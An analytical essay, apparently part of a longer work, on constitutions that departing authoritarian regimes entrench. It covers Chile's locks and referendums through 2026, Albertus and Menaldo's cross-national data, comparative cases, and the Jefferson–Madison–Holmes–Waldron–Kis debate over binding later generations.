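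Suppose 38 per cent of voters want a left-wing constitution, 44 per cent want a right-wing one and 18 per cent want to keep the existing one. Suppose also that everyone in the first two groups prefers the existing constitution to the other group's draft. Then 82 per cent want a new constitution, but 62 per cent reject the left's draft and 56 per cent reject the right's. These figures are close to the actual results of Chile's three votes.

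The example shows only that the two results are compatible, because the electorate also changed. Voting was voluntary in 2020, when about 7.5 million people took part, and compulsory in 2022, when about 13 million did, so millions of the people who voted in 2022 had not voted for a new constitution in 2020. After the 2022 rejection, Prensa Latina, Cuba's state news agency, reported a poll in which 67 per cent of Chileans still wanted to move towards a new text.

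The constitution that survived in 2022 had lost the junta's appointed senators, its ban on Marxist parties and most of the army's special powers. Voters who preferred it to the convention's draft were not approving the 1980 plebiscite or the rules Aylwin had faced. Undurraga Valdés leaves open whether the years of debate weakened the constitution or gave it "belated legitimacy".

### Chile's constitution in late 2026

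The 1980 constitution, as amended, is still in force. According to La Prensa Austral's *Gobierno ingresó al Senado reforma constitucional contra el crimen organizado* (2026), politicians broadly agreed after the second rejection not to reopen the constitutional debate. Kast, a disciple of Guzmán, became president in March 2026, and in August his government proposed an amendment on organised crime.

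President Kast's constitutional reform would have let the president declare a renewable 120-day state of exception without asking Congress. During that time the authorities could have suspended freedom of movement and assembly and intercepted communications. The three main right-wing parties allied with Kast's Republicans rejected the reform, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Chile President's Constitutional Reform Project Criticized as Illiberal by Entire Political Spectrum*. One of them was the UDI, Guzmán's own party. El Mostrador's *Kast rechaza retirar reforma constitucional y pone urgencia de 30 días* (2026) reports that by September the government clearly could not find the 29 votes it needed in the Senate.

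On 7 October five senators from both sides introduced a milder version. It would let the president declare an emergency for 30 days, during which Congress could end it at any time, and any extension would need Congress's authorisation (Senado de Chile, *Presentan reforma constitucional para combatir crimen organizado y fortalecer estado de excepción*, 2026). The proposal went to committee, but it already had enough support to pass the Senate, according to Wilson's *Oposición se divide ante agenda de seguridad y queda en pie forzado* (2026).

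Undurraga Valdés warned that the lower threshold might let each bloc amend the constitution alone whenever it reached four sevenths. No bloc has done so yet. But Kast's amendment is a weak test of the threshold, because three allied parties opposed it, so it might not have won even a simple majority.

Congress has meanwhile tightened the rules for political parties. A reform begun under the previous president, Gabriel Boric, cleared Congress on 30 September with 125 votes and went to the Constitutional Court for review, according to El Mostrador's *Reforma política heredada de Boric cierra su paso por el Congreso* (2026). Parties will need more members, spread across more of the country, to keep their legal status. They must also condemn totalitarianism and political violence in their statements of principles, as Cooperativa's *Congreso despachó a ley la esperada reforma al sistema político*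 (2026) reports. That requirement recalls Article 8, but an elected Congress passed it by a large majority.

### Which policies lasted, and why

The locks were supposed to protect policies as well as politicians. One way to judge whether they protected a policy is to see what happened to it as the locks weakened. If it changed soon after a lock was removed, the lock had probably been preventing the change, but if it survived, voters and parties may have supported it all along.

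The central bank's independence is the clearest case of a rule that parties wanted to keep. Governments across the political spectrum have accepted it since 1990. The convention of 2021–22 could have abolished it without any votes from the right, but its draft kept the bank autonomous, as did the 2023 draft. In 2020 Congress slightly loosened the constitution's ban on central bank lending to the government, so that the bank could buy government bonds from investors in an emergency.

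Tax laws have never needed a supermajority in Congress. While the appointed senators sat, an ordinary majority usually required some support from the right, and Aylwin negotiated his 1990 tax increase with National Renewal. Bachelet raised taxes again in 2014. Kast's large reform package has since cut the corporate tax rate from 27 to 23 per cent (Alemparte, *The Constitutional Politics of Chile's National Reconstruction*, 2026). The package passed its first Senate vote by 26 to 23 (Cooperativa, *La megarreforma del Gobierno superó prueba de fuego en el Senado*, 2026) and won final approval in August. Elections now decide Chilean tax rates, and a later majority could reverse the cut by an equally narrow vote.

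Pensions are a mixed case. In the early 1980s the junta replaced most public pensions with individual accounts that private companies manage. Montes and Vial count this system among the policies that high thresholds protected, but pension laws needed only an absolute majority. The right could deny the Concertación that majority in the 1990s, but not reliably after 2005. Governments since then have kept the private accounts and added a tax-funded pension, first for poorer people and later for nearly everyone over 65.

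In 2020 Congress let workers withdraw part of their pension savings. Only the president may propose ordinary laws on pensions, and Piñera opposed the withdrawals, so Congress amended the constitution instead, which took three fifths of each chamber. Members of his own coalition voted for the amendment. Congress could therefore reach a supermajority when enough voters wanted something badly. Boric had promised to abolish the private companies that manage the accounts, but no such majority formed for that. His 2025 reform added employer contributions and left the companies in place. The accounts have probably lasted because parties disagree about the alternative and savers regard the money as their own.

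The evidence that a lock mattered is much stronger for education. The junta's education law, which took a four-sevenths majority to change, lasted until 2009, although secondary school pupils held mass protests in 2006 to demand its repeal. The government had to negotiate the replacement with the right, and private schools kept their state subsidies. In 2015, with Bachelet's larger majority, Congress began to phase out profits, fees and selection in subsidised schools. The Constitutional Court remained an obstacle, and in 2018 it struck down a clause that would have barred profit-making companies from controlling universities.

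Water rights have had the most direct constitutional protection. The 1981 water code let the state grant permanent, tradable rights to use water, and the constitution treats those rights as private property. Until 2022, amending that provision required two thirds of each chamber. In January 2020, during a long drought, most of the senators who voted supported an amendment to declare water a public good, but it failed because they fell short of two thirds. A 2022 law limited new rights to 30 years and gave priority to drinking water, but existing rights generally remained permanent.

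### Did the locks only slow change?

Vergara thinks the constitution's real purpose was to protect the free-market economy from voters who might question it. In her view, removing the appointed senators changed little because their replacements were just as conservative. Montes and Vial, by contrast, think the locks only slowed reform.

Most of the Concertación's leaders came to defend the economic model they had inherited. Montes and Vial take this as evidence that the model had wide support. But the coalition spent its first fifteen years writing bills that the right's senators could accept, then defended those compromises in successive elections, so its leaders' convictions may partly be a result of the locks. Over the same period, private schools, pension companies and owners of water rights became large interests with reasons to resist change. A policy can therefore survive because of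 its lock even after the lock is removed, so the survival of the pension accounts is limited evidence of what Chileans would have chosen in 1990.

Montes and Vial also wrote before the most serious challenge to their view, the protests of 2019. In May 2005 they could say that no main political force wanted a new constitution, but during the protests the main parties agreed to hold a vote on one. The protests had many causes besides the constitution, and replacing it turned out to be less popular than the 2020 vote suggested. Still, the protests are hard to reconcile with the idea that delay had done little harm.

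"Slowed" is a fair description for the rules of democracy, since the appointed senators lasted fifteen years after the return to elected government and the binomial system lasted twenty-five. Vergara's view fits schools and water better, because delays that long determine what a whole generation gets. A child who started school in March 1990, the week the junta's education law took effect, finished secondary school about seven years before Congress replaced the law.

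## How often departing rulers entrench themselves, and with what effect

Albertus and Menaldo identify 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006, including Chile's in 1990. In 80 of them (66 per cent), the new democracy began under a constitution that a dictatorship had written. Albertus and Menaldo call these elite-biased democracies and the other 42 popular democracies. Inherited constitutions have become more common, from 18 of 33 transitions before 1950 to 62 of 89 since. *A theory of elite-biased democracies* (2021), which models such bargains mathematically, also reports that they are more common than transitions in which the majority chooses the new rules.

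The 80 cases come from only 49 countries, because many democracies collapsed and later returned. Argentina and Peru account for five cases each. By 2006, 26 of the 80 democracies had replaced the constitution they inherited.

### How the study classifies constitutions

Albertus and Menaldo count a country as democratic if it elects its executive and legislature, has more than one party, and has seen power pass from one party to another. Their book opens with South Africa, but the last condition excludes it from their data because the ANC had never lost power to another party.

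Albertus and Menaldo count a constitution as autocratic if a dictatorship drafted and adopted it in years of entirely authoritarian rule. They count Portugal's 1976 constitution as democratic because it took effect in the year of the first elections, even though military officers had helped shape it and kept a council that could review laws. They say that such choices make their estimates conservative.

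The main objection to the coding rule is that it classifies a constitution by when it appeared, not by who wrote it or what it says. It therefore counts Peru's 1979 constitution and Turkey's 1982 constitution as equally autocratic. Peru's military government let voters elect a constituent assembly in 1978. The assembly finished its work in 1979, a year before the generals left power, and gave the vote to people who could not read. Turkey's generals, who had seized power in 1980, appointed the assembly that drafted the constitution and kept the final say for themselves. A provisional article barred any criminal, financial or legal claim over their decisions and stayed in force until 2010.

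Other cases fit the elite-biased label just as awkwardly. Mexico's transition of 2000 counts because the country kept its constitution of 1917, which an elected assembly wrote after a revolution and filled with promises of land reform and labour rights. Hungary in 1990 counts because reformers had heavily rewritten the communist constitution in 1989 instead of replacing it. Their changes included the constitutional court that Elster cites as an example of self-limitation. Romania counts because it held its first free election before replacing the constitution of its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, in 1991. But Ceaușescu had negotiated no part of the transition, and a firing squad had shot him a few months before the election.

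The figure of 66 per cent therefore measures how often democracies start under an old constitution. Departing rulers probably used constitutions to protect themselves in fewer cases, although the coding can also miss cases, as it did with Portugal. Random misclassification would normally blur the difference between the two groups and make any estimated effect too small. The errors may not be random, however, because a dictatorship that lets an elected assembly write the constitution probably faces a stronger opposition than one that appoints the drafters.

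### Which locks are commonest

Albertus and Menaldo list the features of each inherited constitution. The totals below for supermajorities, military vetoes and appointed senators are counts of the entries in their list, and they give the other six totals themselves. Most of the totals are minimums because the list lacks information on many older constitutions.

| Feature | Inherited constitutions that had it |
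|---|---|
| Ban on left-wing parties, in the text or through a court | 56 |
| Proportional representation, at least for some seats | 48 |
| Two legislative chambers | 43 |
| Protection of property rights | 42 |
| Ban on retroactive punishment | 38 |
| Supermajority for amendments | 32 |
| Federalism | 16 |
| Military veto | 11 |
| Appointed senators | 3 |

Chile's designated senators were thus a rarity. Apart from Chile, the list records appointed senators only for Peru in 1980 and Paraguay in 1989.

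Several of the common features are also normal in constitutions that no dictator influenced. Most democracies protect property, and many have two chambers or proportional representation. The book does not give the same totals for the 42 popular democracies, so the table cannot show whether departing rulers favoured these features more than other constitution-makers did.

Some departing elites did have a clear use for such provisions, particularly proportional representation, which protects a party that fears a heavy defeat. In Bulgaria after 1990, prosecutors charged Andrey Lukanov, the last communist prime minister, with corruption. His party held only 44 per cent of the seats in parliament, but it pushed the government into dropping the charges. A gunman killed Lukanov outside his home in 1996.

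### Participation and public spending

Albertus and Menaldo estimate the effects of inherited constitutions by comparing each country with itself under different regimes. They subtract changes that affected all countries in the same year, and control for income, economic growth, population and natural resources. The data on participation cover 156 countries. The measures are indices based largely on experts' ratings, except for the share of adults with the legal right to vote.

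The table compares the gains from moving from dictatorship to each kind of democracy:

| Measure | Gain under popular democracy | Gain under elite-biased democracy | Elite-biased gain as a share of the popular one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with the vote (percentage points) | 7.0 | 3.5 | 49% |
| Range of groups the government consults | 1.53 | 1.21 | 79% |
| Egalitarian democracy (0 to 1) | 0.128 | 0.075 | 59% |
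| Equal distribution of resources (0 to 1) | 0.110 | 0.062 | 56% |
| Representation of disadvantaged groups | 0.328 | 0.252 | 77% |

By these estimates, a country that becomes democratic under an old constitution gets between half and four fifths of the improvement it could have had, though it is still better off on every measure than it was under dictatorship. The gap in voting rights is mostly historical, as Albertus and Menaldo acknowledge, because nearly all democracies now let all adults vote.

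The differences in public finance are smaller. Compared with popular democracies, elite-biased ones spend about 0.5 per cent of GDP less on education, health and housing, against an average of 6.0 per cent for all countries. They collect about 0.6 per cent of GDP less in taxes on income, profits and capital gains, against an average of 6.7 per cent. Their government consumption is lower by 1.8 per cent of GDP, against an average of 18.5 per cent. This difference is the largest but the weakest evidence about redistribution, because government consumption excludes pensions, benefits and other cash transfers.

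Neither kind of democracy differs clearly from dictatorship in social spending. Spending is an estimated 0.3 per cent of GDP higher in popular democracies than in dictatorships and 0.2 per cent lower in elite-biased ones, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Albertus and Menaldo suggest that popular democracy does not raise spending or taxes more because some dictatorships redistribute a great deal, and because owners of capital have found it easier since the 1970s to move their money abroad when taxes rise. They think popular democracies have turned to looser monetary policy instead, and find that these countries are somewhat less likely to fix their exchange rates.

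The study also gives all inherited constitutions the same code, so a text with one mild supermajority rule counts the same as Chile's, with its appointed senators, organic laws and protected generals. The estimates are therefore averages over very different constitutions and cannot show which provisions produced the effects.

### What happened to former dictators

A ruler who gives up power also has to think about his own safety. In *Dealing with Dictators*, Albertus and Menaldo (2014) recorded whether the last ruler before each of 113 transitions between 1875 and 2004 suffered exile, prison or death within a year of leaving office. Five of the 54 rulers whose constitutions survived the transition (9 per cent) met one of these fates, compared with 14 of the other 59 (24 per cent). The gap of 15 percentage points grew to 19 when they accounted for the country's wealth, growth and population,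 any civil war, and the ruler's record in international conflicts.

The comparison depends heavily on how countries are coded. The article also looks at everyone who held power in the year before a transition. In that wider group, 8 of 61 rulers with a surviving constitution were punished, compared with 26 of 84 others. The later book reclassifies a number of countries. Applying its codes to the fates listed in the article changes the figures to 17 of 87 and 17 of 58, which shrinks the gap from about 18 percentage points to 10.

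The rulers who changed groups include Ceaușescu, Alberto Fujimori of Peru, who fled to Japan, and Manuel Noriega of Panama, whom American troops captured. Under the article's coding, no ruler in the group with surviving constitutions had been put to death, but that is no longer true under the book's coding.

Even with its full set of controls, the book finds that a surviving constitution makes the last ruler before a transition 25 per cent less likely to be punished. The result is less certain after controlling for the type of dictatorship. The book also finds that rulers with such constitutions live longer after leaving office. It puts the difference at 5.1 per cent, but its coefficient, 0.512 on a logarithmic scale, implies about 67 per cent. That estimate is based on 76 rulers and excludes those still alive in 2016.

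"Punishment" is a loose description of some of these fates. The data count Michael Collins, who died in an ambush in 1922 during the Irish civil war, as an outgoing autocrat punished by death. They also cover only a ruler's first year out of office, which excludes much of what happened in the most famous cases. Chun Doo-hwan of South Korea counts as safe because nothing happened to him in that year. A court sentenced him to death in 1996, but the sentence was commuted the next year. He went on to play golf at exclusive clubs, having repaid about a quarter of the roughly $200 million in bribes that the supreme court had ordered him to return. Pinochet was arrested in London eight years after he left the presidency. In Turkey, a court sentenced Kenan Evren, who had led the 1980 coup, to life imprisonment in 2014, four years after voters repealed the article that protected him.

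The evidence supports a modest claim about a departing ruler's safety in his first year out of office, when he is probably most afraid. We can infer little from it about whether a constitution can protect him for life.

### Does the constitution make the difference?

A powerful ruler is more likely to get his constitution accepted and is also harder to put on trial, so his power, rather than the constitution, may be what keeps him safe.

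In a hypothetical group of 100 departing dictators, 50 are strong and 50 are weak. Their successors punish 10 per cent of the strong ones and 30 per cent of the weak ones, whether or not the dictator left a constitution. Forty of the strong dictators leave one, but only 10 of the weak ones do. Among the 50 who leave a constitution, 4 strong and 3 weak dictators are punished, or 14 per cent. Among the other 50, 1 strong and 12 weak dictators are, or 26 per cent. The constitutions have no effect, but they appear to cut the risk of punishment almost in half because strong dictators are more likely to leave one.

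This problem is hard to avoid under Albertus and Menaldo's theory, in which rulers impose constitutions when they are strong on the eve of a transition. They try to deal with it by comparing rulers of similar kinds of regime, such as military governments and one-party states, and by taking account of how long each ruler had been in office.

The article also uses instrumental variables. This method requires a factor that makes a surviving constitution more likely but does not otherwise affect the dictator's fate, and it uses only the variation in constitutional survival that this factor explains. The instruments are the strength of the state and of the legislature before the transition. The result holds, but the choice of instruments is open to doubt because either could protect a dictator without any help from the constitution. A strong state may have police and judges who remain loyal to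 him, and a strong legislature may be full of his allies.

The spending results have a similar weakness. Comparing each country with itself over time removes the influence of permanent features such as geography, but not of changes that arrive with democracy. If landowners and generals are unusually strong in the year of a transition, they may keep taxes low afterwards through their money, newspapers and army contacts as well as through the constitution.

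Chile's record is better evidence on this point than the averages, because votes in its Senate show particular rules blocking particular bills. The cross-national study suggests that similar things happened in other countries, but the study's estimates probably mix the effect of the rules with the effect of the people who were powerful enough to write them.

### When inherited constitutions change

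By 2006, 50 of the 80 elite-biased democracies had amended or replaced their constitutions. Eight had fallen back into dictatorship before doing so, and 22 still had the original text. Many of the changes were minor. Albertus and Menaldo count only twelve cases of major amendments that reduced the old elite's advantages. Some changes instead protected those advantages. In 1993 and 1994, Bolivia's parliament, worried about popular demands for reform, raised the majorities needed to amend the constitution.

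With other factors held constant, the old dictator's death raises the rate of constitutional amendment or replacement by 156 per cent. A constitution with a 5 per cent chance of changing in a given year while he lived would have a chance of roughly 13 per cent after his death.

Albertus and Menaldo attribute this partly to the purpose of the entrenched provisions. Some of them, such as a seat in parliament that brings immunity, protect particular people and lose their purpose when those people die. Old allies can also rally around a former dictator while he is alive. Younger politicians on the same side did not commit his crimes, so they have less reason to fear prosecution, and they may even gain from new rules.

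As a check, the study also looked at transitional leaders, who had been in office for less than a year and were there to organise elections. Their deaths should not matter, and the study finds no effect. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for dictators, so the check adds little.

Economic trouble seems to make change more likely once the dictator is gone. A sharp fall in growth after his death raises the rate of change by 123 per cent, while a similar fall during his lifetime has no clear effect. A crisis discredits the existing arrangements and weakens the businesses that profited from them. One Indonesian politician similarly told his fellow drafters in 2000 that amendments "may only be carried out during political upheaval".

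Indonesia is also an exception to the pattern of reform following a dictator's death. Its parliament amended the constitution four times between 1999 and 2002 and ended the army's reserved seats while Suharto, its dictator for three decades, was still alive. Chile is another exception, having abolished its designated senators in 2005, a year before Pinochet died. By then he had lost his reputation, and the appointed seats no longer gave the right an advantage. A dictator's death may often matter because it coincides with such changes.

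Albertus and Menaldo find large improvements after amendments. For example, the share of adults with the right to vote after an amendment is 13.5 percentage points higher than in elite-biased democracies that did not amend their constitutions. This result is partly circular, because some of the amendments, like Belgium's in 1921, consisted of giving more people the vote.

### Sweden's slow escape

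Sweden took more than sixty years to replace the constitution it inherited. In the early twentieth century, its parliament had two chambers. Voters elected the lower chamber directly, though many men were too poor to qualify to vote. Local councils elected the upper chamber, and richer taxpayers had more votes in council elections than poorer ones.

In 1907, Arvid Lindman's conservative government accepted that nearly all men would have to get the vote for the lower chamber, but in return it wanted proportional representation in both chambers. Under the old single-member districts, new working-class voters could have wiped out the conservatives in much of the country. Albertus and Menaldo regard this as a typical case of an elite choosing the electoral system just before it lost control. The reform also let wealthier people keep extra votes, up to a new limit of 40 each, in the local elections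 that indirectly decided the upper chamber.

The study dates Swedish democracy from 1911, when Sweden held its first election under these rules. The weighted vote ended after the First World War, amid fears of revolution, and women first voted for parliament in 1921. Local councils continued to choose the upper chamber until Sweden abolished it at the end of 1970. The country adopted a new constitution in 1974.

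Albertus and Menaldo argue that Sweden remained fairly unequal until it got rid of the last of these rules. The dates fit this argument badly. Sweden introduced a much more generous basic pension in 1948 and an earnings-related one in 1959, while it still had the upper chamber and the old constitution. In their main comparison, Albertus and Menaldo count Sweden as an elite-biased democracy throughout that period. The end of the weighted vote is a more plausible turning point than the new constitution.

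The upper chamber also ended up helping the Social Democrats. Its members served eight-year terms, and only a few seats came up each year, so its majority lagged well behind public opinion. This delay had once protected conservatives from the growing labour movement. By the 1950s the Social Democrats held the majority there, and the delay helped them stay in government when they did badly in lower-chamber elections. They were slow to abolish the chamber, as Chile's Concertación was to give up the binomial system.

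### Three designs compared

Myanmar, Thailand and Hungary show that a lock's effect depends heavily on whether it needs votes from the public. The table gives the share of elected seats each side needed, assuming that everyone attended and all appointed members voted with the old rulers.

| Decision | Appointed seats | Votes needed | Elected seats opponents needed | Elected seats the old rulers needed to block them |
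|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar: amending the 2008 constitution | 166 of 664 | 499 | More than exist | None |
| Thailand: choosing a prime minister, 2019 to 2024 | 250 of 750 | 376 | 376 of 500 (75%) | 125 of 500 (25%) |
| Hungary: changing a two-thirds law | None | 133 of 199 | 133 of 199 (67%) | 67 of 199 (34%) |

Myanmar's army held a referendum on its constitution in May 2008, days after a cyclone that killed about 140,000 people. The constitution lets the commander-in-chief appoint a quarter of parliament and requires more than three quarters of all members to approve an amendment. An amendment therefore needs 499 of the 664 votes, so the 498 elected members cannot pass one without the support of at least one appointee.

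Aung San Suu Kyi's party, the National League for Democracy, won 390 seats in 2015. This was 59 per cent of the total, enough to choose a president and pass ordinary laws. The constitution barred Suu Kyi from the presidency because her sons were British citizens, so her party passed an ordinary law creating the office of state counsellor for her. In 2020 the party proposed an amendment to reduce the army's seats gradually, but the army's members blocked it.

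Writing before 2021, Albertus and Menaldo reported that Myanmar's army had successfully defended its position. But the National League for Democracy won another landslide in November 2020, and on 1 February 2021 the army arrested the party's leaders and seized power. The constitution still let the army block amendments, but it did not let the army choose the government, and the army had lost two elections in a row by huge margins. After the coup, its opponents declared the constitution void, and many took up arms.

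The army held new elections between December 2025 and January 2026, but only in the parts of the country it could reach. Suu Kyi's party could not run because the army's election commission had dissolved it. The army's party won, and the new parliament made the coup's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, president. The army still appoints a quarter of parliament's members.

The generals who took power in Thailand in 2014 appointed the drafters of the 2017 constitution, which voters approved in a 2016 referendum. For the constitution's first five years, 250 senators chosen by the generals joined the 500 elected representatives in choosing the prime minister. A candidate needed 376 of the 750 votes, so one with the Senate's full support needed only 126 representatives.

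In Thailand's May 2023 election a reformist party, Move Forward, came first and formed an alliance with 312 seats, or 62 per cent of the lower house. When parliament voted on a prime minister in July, Move Forward's leader, Pita Limjaroenrat, received 324 votes, about 50 too few, because only 13 senators supported him. The second-largest party then left the alliance and formed a government with parties close to the army. The Senate thus changed who governed the country through its vote on the prime minister, without passing or blocking any laws.

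The Thai Senate's power to vote on the prime minister expired in 2024, as the constitution had provided, and a new Senate of 200 members took over. Candidates from twenty occupational groups choose the senators from among themselves, so ordinary voters still have no say. Any constitutional amendment needs the support of at least a third of the senators, or 67, even if all 500 representatives vote for it. Senators also approve appointments to the Constitutional Court, which dissolved the Move Forward party in August 2024 and removed two prime ministers within about a year.

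In February 2026 Thais voted in favour of writing a new constitution. Parliament must first amend the existing one to allow this, which requires the senators' consent. The finished draft then needs another referendum.

In Hungary, Fidesz relied entirely on winning seats. It needed 67 of the 199 seats in parliament to block changes to its two-thirds laws, but in April 2026 it won only 52 under the electoral system that had favoured it in office.

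An appointed bloc like Myanmar's would have protected Fidesz from this, but a party that had repeatedly won elections could hardly have justified one. Some subjects still require a two-thirds vote after the new government's July amendment, and Fidesz will have a veto over those if it wins 67 seats at the next election.

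## Whether binding successors can be justified

An outgoing elite usually writes rules to suit itself, but a rule can be good even if its author wrote it for selfish reasons. Sweden's conservatives introduced proportional representation to protect themselves, and Sweden still elects its parliament that way. Sincere people can also write bad rules. Most Americans who campaigned for a constitutional ban on alcohol believed that it would reduce poverty and violence. The ban was ratified in 1919, and repealing it in 1933 required the approval of two thirds of each house of Congress and three quarters of the states.

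How a country adopted a rule is a separate matter. González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, discusses Japan's 1947 constitution, which the Allied occupiers largely imposed. It gave the Japanese the right to choose and dismiss public officials. He thinks political rights of this kind are democratic because of their content, whoever wrote them. The constitution also banned forced marriage. Since that ban does not set up a form of government, he thinks its democratic status depends mainly on how the country adopted it, and he therefore calls it undemocratic.

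Hardly anyone would repeal the ban on forced marriage because its origin was undemocratic, so a rule can be right even if it began that way. Chile's junta could likewise have written a democratic electoral law, but its laws on schools and water began without democratic standing, however well they worked. The motives of those who wrote a rule are still useful evidence. People who gain from a rule have a reason to exaggerate how much it helps everyone else, so their arguments for it need more checking.

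### Jefferson's nineteen years

In September 1789, while the French assembly was working on a constitution, Jefferson wrote in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* that nobody on either side of the Atlantic seemed to have asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought he could prove it has no such right.

Jefferson started from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that living people may use it and enjoy what it produces but may not burden it for later generations. If a man could burden his land with debts that outlast him, he could spend the income of several generations, and the land would in effect belong to the dead. A society has no rights beyond those of its members, so a whole generation cannot impose such debts either.

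Jefferson then calculated how long a generation lasts. Using a French table of deaths, he imagined a society with the same number of births every year and found that half of the people over 21 at any given time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that debts, laws and constitutions all expire naturally after 19 years, because by then most of the adults who agreed to them have died. Enforcing them for longer, he wrote, is "an act of force, and not of right".

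One of his examples is a loan from Genoa to Louis XV's France. The lenders charge no interest for 19 years, then collect 12⅝ per cent of the original loan every year for ever. That equals 5 per cent interest on a debt that has grown at 5 per cent a year for 19 years. The borrowers spend the money on food and drink and leave the payments to people who had no say in the loan.

Jefferson argued that letting later generations repeal laws they dislike would be as good as giving those laws an expiry date only if the majority could always get its way fairly. He thought no form of government allows this, because representation is unequal, factions take over public bodies, and every proposal has to get past several checks.

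The 100-seat legislature shows how much the default matters. Under the two-thirds rule, the Blues' 40 seats would be enough to save their flat tax. If the tax lapsed unless parliament renewed it by an ordinary vote, they would need 51 votes and would be 11 short.

### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that Jefferson's idea was a great one but did not suit human affairs. He argued that a constitution that lapsed every 19 years would never gain the respect that comes with age. Factions would form around each renewal, and if people failed to agree in time, the country would have no government.

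Madison also thought that the living inherit both the earth in its natural state and the improvements the dead have made, and that they owe something in return for those improvements. For example, a debt that paid for repelling an invasion benefits people not yet born. He proposed testing such burdens by whether the living owe more than they have received.

His strongest point concerned ordinary laws. Most property rights depend on them, so property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would have less reason to work and invest. The checks and factions that make repeal difficult would also make renewal difficult, so a law that everybody needed might lapse because parliament could not agree on its replacement.

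Madison preferred to rely on tacit assent, the assumption that people accept an established law if they do not object to it. He doubted that any society could do without this assumption, because people born into a country have never expressly agreed to obey its majority.

However, tacit assent is a poor defence of an entrenched provision, because it infers agreement from the absence of objections, and Chile's voters did object. They elected a coalition that wanted to abolish the designated senators but could not. Madison's test for debts is more helpful. Chile's independent central bank arguably passes it, since governments of every kind have chosen to keep the bank. The designated senators pass only if their seats helped persuade the dictatorship to leave power.

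Madison still wanted legislators to keep Jefferson's principle in mind as a "salutary curb" on unjust burdens, and he admitted that few of the burdens nations had inherited would pass his own test.

### Holmes on procedures that make self-government possible

Holmes argues that binding later generations can give them powers they would otherwise lack. His case has three steps:

1. A collection of individuals cannot decide anything together until it has a procedure for deciding.
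2. If the procedure is open to change at every vote, people who lose will attack the procedure instead of accepting the result.
3. Founders who make the procedure hard to change therefore enable their successors to govern themselves.

Consani (2015), in *Constitutional precommitment and collective autonomy*, also compares constitutional limits to everyday precautions, such as putting the alarm clock on the other side of the bedroom. Someone who does this gives up an easy way to switch it off in order to get up on time. A minimum wage works in a similar way, because workers who cannot legally accept less may end up with more of what they want.

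One objection is that a procedure can be stable without legally binding successors. New Zealand requires 75 per cent of members of parliament, or a referendum, to change a few electoral rules such as the voting age, yet parliament could repeal that requirement by a simple majority. The parties have left it in place, apparently because they respect it and would expect trouble if they repealed it. Holmes could plausibly answer that newer democracies cannot count on such habits, but then the need to bind successors would depend on the country.

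A bigger problem, at least for outgoing elites, is that Holmes's argument supports having some fixed procedure but no particular one, so it doesn't justify the advantage a procedure gives its authors. Chile needed an electoral law in 1989, but proportional representation would have met that need as well as the binomial system did, without letting a coalition with a third of the vote take half the seats. In Thailand, the generals' 250 senators helped parliament choose a prime minister, but parliament could have chosen one without them.

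Holmes goes further and defends keeping some very divisive questions out of politics. Consani objects that judging democracy by its results would mean calling a monarchy democratic if it protected rights and welfare. This is a reasonable objection to removing questions from the agenda, since those who remove them also decide the answer in the meantime, but it is unfair to Holmes's argument about procedures, which depends on people continuing to use them.

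### Waldron's objections

Waldron replies that Holmes is not describing precommitment, because agreeing on how to make decisions doesn't rule out any particular one, whereas Ulysses ruled out swimming to the Sirens. A bill of rights that judges enforce is more like the ropes that held Ulysses, but *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* gives two reasons why Waldron thinks even this comparison fails.

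One difference between a nation and Ulysses is that citizens disagree in good faith. Ulysses' earlier order deserves to prevail because he is out of his mind when he begs for release. Legislators who disagree with a constitution's framers are mostly calm people with different opinions, so there is no reason to treat the earlier majority's opinion as the people's true one and the later majority's as madness. Nations do sometimes panic, but panics pass, and a compulsory delay would deal with them without giving anyone a lasting veto.

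Judges also have to use their own judgment. Ulysses's crew had an exact order to keep him tied up until the ship was past the island. Constitutions promise equality or "just and equitable" compensation, and judges must work out what those words require in cases that nobody foresaw. A court that does this cannot claim to be merely carrying out the people's instructions.

Waldron (2006) imagines a citizen who has lost a dispute about rights. She asks why the people who decided it were entitled to do so, and why they did not give more weight to views like hers. If a legislature decided, its defenders can say that she had an equal vote in choosing the members, and that each member had an equal vote on the law. If the United States Supreme Court decided, its defenders can say that an elected president chose the judges and elected senators approved them. Waldron calls the second answer a "staggeringly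 inadequate response" compared with the first. Although the judges represent nobody, they also settle their disagreements by majority vote, sometimes five to four.

A Chilean who asked the same questions in 1990 about the nine designated senators would have received an even worse answer, because no elected official had chosen or approved any of them. But Waldron limits his case against judges to countries whose elections and legislatures work reasonably well, so it does not count against the Chilean court that insisted on a fair plebiscite in 1985, when there was no elected legislature to overrule.

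### Kis's reply

The Hungarian philosopher János Kis accepts both differences Waldron draws between Ulysses and a nation, but argues that precommitment can still be justified. He first points out that Waldron's objections would also apply to parliaments. Elected representatives are a tiny minority of citizens who often disagree with the majority and follow their own judgment instead of taking orders. Since Waldron accepts parliaments, he needs to explain how people can hand over decisions and still govern themselves.

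Kis compares procedures and does not rely on the idea of a clear-headed self restraining a clouded one. If one procedure is more likely than another to lead to correct decisions, people have a reason to commit themselves to it, even if they are all always sane and well-meaning.

People who disagree about which decisions are correct may still agree on which procedure is better, because they can compare the incentives each creates. Kis illustrates this by comparing parliaments with direct popular votes. A theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet seems to favour the largest possible electorate. If each voter independently has a 55 per cent chance of picking the better of two options, the majority in a group of 101 voters will pick it about 84 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

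Kis objects that each voter's chance of being right will not stay at 55 per cent as the electorate grows. One voter among millions has almost no influence on the result, so she has little reason to study the question, and uninformed voters may make the same mistakes. They may underestimate the cost of public services, for instance, because they do not notice all the taxes they pay. If each voter's chance of being right drops to 48 per cent, the majority in a group of 1,001 voters will be right only about 10 per cent of the time. Representatives have the time and staff to inform themselves, and their votes are much more likely to affect the result.

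But representatives also need to be re-elected. A party may give in to a popular prejudice it knows is mistaken because it believes that losing to its rivals would do even more harm. Kis thinks that anyone whose rights this violates is entitled to have the decision checked by people who do not need those votes, such as judges. Judges have to hear the complaint even if it comes from a member of a group too small to interest any party.

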